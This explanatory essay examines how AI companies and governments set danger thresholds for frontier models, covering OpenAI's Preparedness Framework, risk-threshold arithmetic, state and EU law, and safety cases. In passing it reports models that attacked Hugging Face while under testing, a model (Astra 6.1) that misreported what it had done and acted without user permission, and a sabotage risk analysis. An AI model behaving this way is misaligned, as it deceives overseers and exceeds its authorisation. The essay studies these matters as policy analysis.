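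OpenAI's main change was to how it checks safeguards. It used to repeat the capability tests on the protected model and see whether the score had fallen. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would do badly on those tests and so appear safe, even if a determined user could get around the refusals in an afternoon. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. In this case, defenders of the companies are plainly right that they revise their rules because they learn. The drawback of the new method is that it produces a judgement rather than a score.

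### The rival-release clause

The 2025 version also says OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without those safeguards. OpenAI must still judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and it must stay more protective than the rival.

Fortune read the clause as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that, because it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not drop them. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. Suppose a careless company lets anyone download a model that automates cyberattacks. A second such model with somewhat better protection adds little to the danger, so OpenAI could truthfully find that the condition was met. If every careful company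 had a similar clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

Competitors' models also affect ordinary decisions about safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether protections are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have already released. The framework doesn't make clear whether lowering the standard for this reason would also require a public announcement.

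Supporters of the exception can argue that it is sensible to have one. If criminals can already download a dangerous model, keeping a comparable one from paying customers protects few people and may leave those defending against attacks with worse tools. METR's original proposal also had an exception for rivals, but only as a last resort, and the developer had to admit to the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI only has to announce that it has adjusted its safeguards. It doesn't have to try anything else first, and it decides for itself whether the conditions hold. The argument therefore supports having an exception, but not one this easy to use.

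### Changes missing from the list

In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under the 2025 version of its framework, it works with outside evaluators only if "we deem that a deployment warrants" deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. In 2023 it also promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 version calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The list of key changes does not mention that OpenAI dropped either promise, and describes the new approach to elicitation only as more detailed.

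OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change. It was releasing models more often, and it wrote that it needed tests that could keep up. An outside audit of every evaluation might have been slow, and qualified auditors were scarce. But a company that defends a change as the result of learning has to say what it learned, and OpenAI didn't do that here. Its list didn't mention the change either.

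### Loose wording and unstated assurance

A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what novices could get from the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. Suppose one novice in a thousand succeeds with the model's help and none succeeds without it. Some experts would call that meaningful because a thousand people might try, while others would want to see the average novice make real progress. The framework gives no number, so two honest panels could disagree about whether the same results make the model High.

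OpenAI defines some thresholds more exactly. A model meets one test for Critical in AI self-improvement if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but the dispute would be about dates. However, OpenAI could confirm the result only after months of the acceleration it was worried about, which is presumably why it added a vaguer early sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

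The wording is even looser for safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The framework lists kinds of evidence that staff could collect, such as how long it takes to fix a newly discovered way around the model's refusals, or how well experts do when they try to get past the safeguards, but it doesn't state how sure the company must be. If ten experts spend a week attacking a model and one of them gets a working answer about a pathogen, the text allows OpenAI to conclude that it has sufficiently minimised the risk, because a monitor would have caught the user, or that it hasn't, because one success is enough for a terrorist.

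Staff do have to decide what result would be good enough for each safeguard, but they do so while preparing a particular deployment, when they already know the model and probably its launch date. The safeguard standard decides whether a High model can be released, yet staff may set it after the model exists, a weakness that the definition of High doesn't have.

### Two assessments of the texts

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried to measure how much companies commit to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on every criterion.

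Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification: finding and modelling dangers | 16% | 47% |
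| Risk analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the researchers found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers, which supports thezvi's complaint and extends it beyond OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured their risk against competitors', and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

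The study graded whether a commitment appeared in a document, so these percentages don't measure safety. A company might do more than it promised, or less. Scoring also took subjective judgement, and the graders based their benchmark on an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. A company that disagreed with his view of good risk management would score badly for that reason alone. Publishing the reasons for every score helps, because a company can dispute them one at a time.

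Sam Coggins and colleagues examined only OpenAI's policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They used affordance analysis, a method from the study of technology for identifying what a thing demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving but doesn't prevent it. They also compared the policy's coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks maintained at MIT. They found that the policy called for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encouraged the release of systems with what they called "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allowed the chief executive to release more dangerous systems.

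The narrow coverage is partly deliberate, since OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophes and the catalogue includes many lesser harms. The paper's title is also easy to misread, because it is about what the framework's text guarantees, and a company can consistently do more than its policy requires. But a classification is supposed to give outsiders more to rely on than the company's good intentions, and it doesn't if the text leaves every important step to the company's discretion.

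Companies usually answer that the science is young and some judgement is unavoidable. Stelling and colleagues partly agree, writing that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience and that discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. But their figures suggest that young science explains only some of the low scores. In risk analysis, where companies would need better science, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%. In governance it reaches 75%, because other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, yet the median company scores 20%. A company can therefore blame young science for failing to put a probability on a biological attack, but not for failing to write down who may stop a launch.

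### Advice that executives may reject

OpenAI's written framework lets the company's leadership "approve or reject" the advice of a Safety Advisory Group whose members the leadership appoints. If the group found a week before a launch that the safeguards were inadequate, the chief executive could reject the finding and release the model. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for such decisions, but the framework doesn't expressly require it to tell the public that its advisers disagreed. Employees, however, can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and report a suspected breach of the policy.

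Few other AI companies offer stronger examples of internal oversight. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and the median company got 0% for having an executive whose job is to oversee risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three others mentioned anything similar. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Other dangerous industries use risk executives and internal auditors to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

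Defenders answer that somebody has to make the final decision. An advisory group with a veto would also be hard to hold to account, and might be too cautious, since its members would take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. Defenders can add that OpenAI's board has the power to reverse any decision and order a different course, a real check that critics often leave out.

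But the board can act on a disagreement only if it knows about it. Its safety committee receives "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the committee each time the leadership rejects the group's advice. Directors may also hesitate to overrule a chief executive on whom the company depends. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

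The defenders are right that advisers shouldn't necessarily make the final decision. But that doesn't justify letting the person who receives their advice choose them, or not telling the public when he rejects it. OpenAI could change both practices now, without any progress in the science of testing.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic had overhauled its own policy earlier in 2026.

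OpenAI's reason for the revision was that serious risks now arise during development as well as after release. The 2025 version concentrates on the safeguards that must be in place before release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. OpenAI wants the new version to combine monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. Some of the rules it has already adopted are more exact than anything it wrote about safeguards in 2025. For example, if its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In this case, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its rules stricter.

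No new version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk describes reviews at several stages but doesn't replace the thresholds. Nobody outside the company can yet know whether the rewrite will tighten the definition of High, keep the rival-release clause or restore the promise of outside audits.

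The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI discussed the safeguards required for critical capabilities in *Path to Astra*, the post announcing the classification. By then it knew which model the requirements would apply to and was preparing to release it. Defenders can fairly say that nobody could have worked out the technical details before such a model existed, but OpenAI could have decided in 2025 whether anyone outside the company would have to approve the standard, and it left that open.

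## The case for thresholds set by public authorities

Testers can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network, but how many successful attacks the public should tolerate depends on what people value. Some researchers conclude that a public body should set the limit, since most of the people an attack would harm have no say in the company that built the model. Even these researchers hesitate to give regulators the whole job of classification, because regulators in other industries limit the probability of a disaster, and nobody can yet estimate that probability well for AI.

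### How much risk is too much

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the argument most fully. The paper, from a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, looks at how regulators limit danger in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and shipping. Those regulators often set a risk threshold. In Britain's nuclear industry, for example, a plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until any further step would cost grossly more than it was worth.

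No experiment could show that one in 10,000 is the right limit. Somebody had to decide how much a life is worth, how much people benefit from the electricity, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies already make choices like these, implicitly, whenever they release a model. They call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They say little about why, but the people a catastrophe would hurt can vote out a government, and they have no such power over a chief executive.

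However, regulators disagree about how much risk to accept. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the likelihood they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between activities, such as moving chemicals and running a tunnel. The rest suggests that regulators have no special insight into the correct answer. Their claim to decide comes from answering to the public, so regulators who don't answer to the public have a weaker claim.

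At present, a company's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons might allow very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. A risk threshold would express both limits in expected deaths or dollars, so that they could be compared. It would also leave the company free to find the cheapest safeguard that works. And if the regulator sets the threshold before testing, the company can't decide afterward that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

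A company can still skew its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that it could exploit the uncertainty to get the number it wanted, and the number would look scientific. There are hardly any past AI disasters to check it against. They therefore recommend starting from a tolerable level of harm, working out which abilities would push the risk past it, and using those abilities as capability thresholds. For now, they think companies should rely mainly on these thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, and use estimates of the risk itself only to inform the decision. A high estimate might, for instance, oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

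Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found that experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. In the autumn of 2024 they invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Many of those invited belonged to a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Participants also generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. They disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool, but participants weren't asked about this directly, so the results don't show how many held that view.

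Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and the survey borrowed some of that paper's definitions, which makes it more significant that the respondents didn't simply endorse regulators. The two positions are compatible if a regulator makes the final decision after hearing from everyone else. The US nuclear regulator did something similar in the 1980s, when it consulted the public on its safety goals.

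### A worked example: one extra catastrophe in 1,000 years

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government will tolerate one extra catastrophic biological attack in 1,000 years as the price of having a new AI model, and suppose that 50 groups try to carry out such an attack each year. One attack in 1,000 years is a yearly probability of 0.001. Sharing that among the 50 groups gives:

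0.001 ÷ 50 = 0.00002

The model may therefore raise each group's chance of success by at most two in 100,000, for example from 1% to 1.002%.

No trial could detect a difference this small. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they would have to use a harmless task of similar difficulty. If nobody could complete the task unaided, testers would need to see about 150,000 attempts with the model all fail before they could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.00002. If 1% of people could complete it unaided, testers would need several hundred million attempts with the model and as many without it. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's persuasiveness had just over 3,800 participants.

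The number of attackers matters just as much. With 500 groups instead of 50, the allowance for each falls to 0.000002. An AI company has no good way to count terrorist groups, but an intelligence service may have one. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about attackers and about society's weak points.

Somebody also has to divide the total allowable risk among companies. If ten companies each released a model that used up the whole allowance, the public would face an extra attack every century, though no company would have broken the limit. A company can't solve this by tightening its own framework, because it doesn't control the other nine. This seems a better argument for a public limit than any argument about regulators' judgment.

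Koessler and colleagues suggest making the estimate more manageable by breaking an attack into stages and having different assessors estimate each. Suppose a group has to plan the attack, acquire a pathogen, grow it, prepare it for use and release it, and has a 10% chance of getting through each stage.

| Case | Chance at the five stages | Chance of a successful attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
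| No model | 10% at each | 0.00001 | None |
| Model doubles the chance at one stage | 20% at one, 10% at four | 0.00002 | 0.00001, within the limit |
| Model doubles the chance at two stages | 20% at two, 10% at three | 0.00004 | 0.00003, over the limit |

On these figures, a model would be allowed to double a group's chances at one stage but not at two. This rule is a capability threshold that testers could check. A trial with about 200 people using the model and 200 without it would usually detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

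But the rule depends on five guesses. If the true chance at every stage were 20%, doubling one of them would add 0.00032, 16 times the limit. Multiplying the stages together also assumes that they are independent, but a group skilled enough to grow a pathogen is probably better than average at preparing it. A company can use the calculation to decide which abilities to worry about most, but not to certify that a model stays within one catastrophe in 1,000 years.

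### Aviation's one in a billion

In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so manufacturers can't test for the limit directly. But they have long records of how often individual parts fail, and they add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours.

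AI developers have no such records. They also have to consider attackers, who, unlike mechanical faults, can change their approach and try again after a failed attempt.

Experts discussed the comparison at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together people from AI companies, aviation and nuclear power. According to the OECD's summary, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants thought that similar figures would be hard to set for a technology so new and with so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That precedent is a good reason to start work on thresholds for AI, but not to trust the first numbers produced. The participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it. "One catastrophe in 1,000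 years" sounds scientific, but the calculation above gives no reason to choose it over one in 100 or one in 10,000.

### Who sets thresholds under current law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models, and all three leave companies to write their own capability thresholds.

The EU's AI Act sets only one numerical threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute. Above it, a developer must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't define what level of capability is too high. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. A company that signs must define risk tiers for cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological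 and nuclear weapons. The tiers must describe measurable capabilities and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company also sets its own criteria for accepting the remaining risk and must justify them.

The Commission's AI Office receives the company's framework and a report on each model. It doesn't approve the tiers before a release, but it can find afterwards that they fall short of the Act. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, and ask the company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is more. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission can reject that too.

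California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies the severity needed for a risk threshold but not the probability. Large developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use, and must follow it. If a company breaks its framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or how it manages them, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

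A Californian company can comply with the law by choosing a lax threshold, describing it honestly and following it. The penalties may even encourage laxity, because the attorney general can accuse a company of breaking any exact promise in its framework. But the law does give people more reason to trust a classification, because a company that announces "below High" while hiding tests that pointed the other way now risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment.

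New York came closer to a public standard. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts could have decided what was unreasonable, much as they decide what counts as careless driving. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the text with wording close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

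### How OpenAI translates its levels for regulators

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, OpenAI had to restate its own levels in legal terms. OpenAI uses the document both as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's Code.

The document grades models in three tiers. In cybersecurity, Tier 2 covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, and its wording is nearly the same as that of the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 covers models that find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, which is the framework's Critical level. Tier 1 covers weaker models, including some that give "material technical assistance" to attackers who use known methods. Regulators therefore get a level below High, whereas OpenAI had dropped its own lower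 level from the framework a year earlier.

The document adopts California's threshold for severe harm, which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the biology threshold stayed the same, and Tier 2 repeats High's wording about meaningful help for novices. Koessler and colleagues recommend deciding how much harm is tolerable, then working out which abilities could cause more than that. If OpenAI had done this, lowering the (severity) threshold so far would probably have changed at least some of the capability thresholds. OpenAI could answer that a novice who can make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000, so the same ability matters under either definition of severe harm. That may be true, but the document doesn't include this reasoning.

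OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability of harm as well as its severity, but its tiers contain no probabilities, and its test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area better handled by monitoring after release. If the AI Office wanted to reject part of a company's framework, this would be an obvious part to consider first.

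Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". A more charitable reading, which OpenAI gives for its own two documents, is that a company may want to go further than the law in some areas and change its internal policy more often. Either way, the public has to read two sets of definitions to find out what a company has promised.

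### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits that would bind more than one company. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common measure of progress and stop together at certain points on it. He believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and he wants to track that stage with a measure called perplexity.

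A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

where N is the number of tokens in the text. Lower is better. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, would be about 0.69. Perplexity itself is the exponential of that, or 2, and the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely words.

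*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and admits he doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written-out reasoning.

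A perplexity limit would partly address thezvi's complaint that OpenAI's framework covers only named dangers, because it would also stop a model whose dangerous ability nobody had thought of. Unlike a compute threshold, it would catch improvements from better training methods as well as from more computing power.

However, perplexity misses a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. Under a perplexity limit, the two models would have counted as about equally dangerous. Pachocki concedes the point about reasoning. According to Mint's *Explained*, he also acknowledges that companies test on different data, that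 perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 90, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.5, so a common limit between those values would stop one model and not the other. Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

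Sam Altman endorsed the idea. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The proposal would also leave companies to set the limits. A company would find it harder to change a common limit than its own, but the public would have no more say than before.

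### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving the government that power. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a law on the most advanced models. A Japanese report from Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), summarises them in some detail.

Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. A government agency or a government-approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable. Companies would also have to let evaluators work inside the company. A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait. A model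 that reached a given level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop its training or deployment if it didn't.

That last principle would turn a company's release gate into law. The waiting period instead gives people time to study a new model before they have agreed how dangerous it is. Anthropic is trying out a version on itself, but for only 14 days.

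Amodei had already moved some way in this direction in June, when Anthropic proposed a federal agency that could block or withdraw models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration. The June rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Neither version defines "unacceptable" numerically. The agency would have to answer the question that Koessler and colleagues raised, with no instructions from the legislature on how to do so.

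### Weak regulators and powerful companies

The Federal Aviation Administration shows both what a safety regulator can achieve and how it can fail. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and a House of Representatives investigation blamed the two crashes on Boeing's conduct and the agency's poor oversight. An AI regulator would be even more tempted to rely on the companies, because they employ most of the people who understand the models. Koessler and colleagues accept that checking a company's risk estimates would take a lot of expertise and that the regulator might have to produce its own.

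thezvi, who supports Amodei's principles, asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. An ineffective regulator could also do active harm. As the credit ratings showed, official recognition makes people rely on a grade without making the grade any more accurate.

Other critics expect the largest companies to write the rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also argued that only companies with many lawyers could cope with such rules, which would shut out new competitors. The June proposal answers part of this by largely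 exempting small companies, but it doesn't help a company that is about to grow past the limits or stop Anthropic from influencing what the agency counts as safe.

Amodei's proposals don't look like a simple attempt at regulatory capture, though. The waiting period would slow Anthropic too, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have complied with the regulations. But a rule that slows every company puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone would. Some politicians think he asked for far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The legislature itself would then set the threshold, and no regulator could be captured on whether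 to allow such a system, though somebody would still have to decide which systems counted.

### Limits that go out of date

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation could be "ill-conceived and obstruct progress". He compared companies' early frameworks to a rough first version of a product, which improves as people use it. On this view, lawmakers should encourage companies to revise their thresholds quickly rather than set the details themselves. This is probably the best defence of California's approach, which lets a company rewrite its framework whenever it learns something but requires it to publish the change.

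The pace of progress makes the problem worse. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the perplexity figures that OpenAI had published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one. Under Anthropic's June proposal, the government would review its criteria at least once a year, which would have been reasonable at the old rate but looks slow at the new one. The acceleration may be smaller than it appears, since OpenAI measured it on a small set of its own code, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is an artefact of the measurement.

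A risk threshold doesn't go out of date in the same way. If one extra catastrophe in 1,000 years was too many in 2026, it will be too many in 2030, however good the models are by then. The list of abilities that would cause one does go out of date. A legislature could therefore fix the tolerable level of harm and have an agency update the capability thresholds. But the agency would need to act within weeks, and public consultation takes longer than that.

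### Resistance in Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a federal threshold, requiring companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. That year, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI, without setting federal safety rules instead, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Since then his administration has preferred voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further.

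Opponents of regulation argue that fifty sets of state rules would burden American companies and that delay would help China. Amodei himself says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 60- to 90-day wait could therefore use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if Chinese developers didn't also wait, although companies could keep working with their older models meanwhile. Amodei replies that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that export controls can protect it.

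According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. That would improve the chances of a bill like the one Amodei describes, but the president could still veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

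## The case for a written safety argument instead of a level

Companies, critics and legislators argue over who should set an AI model's danger level, but some researchers, and lately some of the companies, doubt that a level is the right way to describe the risk. A reader can't tell from a "High" rating in cybersecurity who can use the model or how, though the risk depends on both. The same rating also covers a model that barely meets the definition and one that is almost "Critical". Those who doubt levels want the company to write out its whole argument about a model's risks so that others can judge it.

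OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had problems that a capability level would miss. OpenAI cancelled the model's release in September 2026. In an interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The High and Critical levels describe a model's abilities, so knowing Astra's level in every category wouldn't have revealed either of these tendencies.

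### How a safety case works

Engineers call such a written argument a safety case. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to persuade a regulator that their platforms were safe, not just show that they had followed a list of rules. Carmakers, airlines, railways, hospitals and nuclear plants also use safety cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that has done much of the work of adapting them to AI.

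The Institute explains that a company needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. It takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, under which the case covers a particular use in a particular environment. Someone then has to challenge the argument, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It splits that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The outline below does something similar for an invented model.

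| Part | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model won't enable people without hacking skills to break into a hospital's network. |
| Context | Customers use the model through a monitored service and can't download or retrain it. The claim lapses after six months, or sooner if the company changes the model. |
| Argument | An attacker has to find a flaw, exploit it and move through the network. The test of the second step is easier than the real thing, so a model that can't pass the test can't carry out the attack. |
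| Evidence | Hospital security staff confirmed the list of steps. The model failed all 60 of its attempts at the exploitation test. Testers kept a log of every prompt and tool they tried. |
| Challenge | A reviewer who didn't work on the model objects that 60 failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 5%, and that an attacker can keep trying. |
| Decision | The head of safety refuses a general release and asks for 3,000 attempts. |

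The reviewer is right to worry. If the true success rate were 5%, someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once:

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.994

If the model failed all 3,000 attempts, the highest plausible success rate would fall to about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be just under 10%, which the head of safety might still find too high for a hospital. If the company had published only "below High" after the first 60 attempts, nobody outside the company would have known which step of the safety argument was weak.

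This argument depends on the model being unable to do something, so the Institute expects such arguments to stop working as models gain abilities. A company would then have to show that its safeguards hold, or that the model doesn't tend to misbehave. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) lists the alternatives, which include comparing a system with one that people already accept and explaining what causes its behaviour. The paper also explains why the traditional method suits AI poorly. A model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training, its behaviour varies with the prompt, and its risks change when someone retrains it or connects it to new tools. A safety case for a model may therefore go out of date much faster than one for an oil platform.

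### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models and protections into a series of AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. The company began loosening the scheme in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was still well short of a dangerous ability. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

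One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed this threshold, but it said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, even though the policy required such an analysis only for models above the threshold.

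This is good evidence for preferring written safety arguments to levels. If Anthropic had announced only the classification, readers would have seen a firm "no", though its staff had reached that answer hesitantly. The sabotage analysis was more useful than the classification, and it existed only because the company had decided not to rely on the classification.

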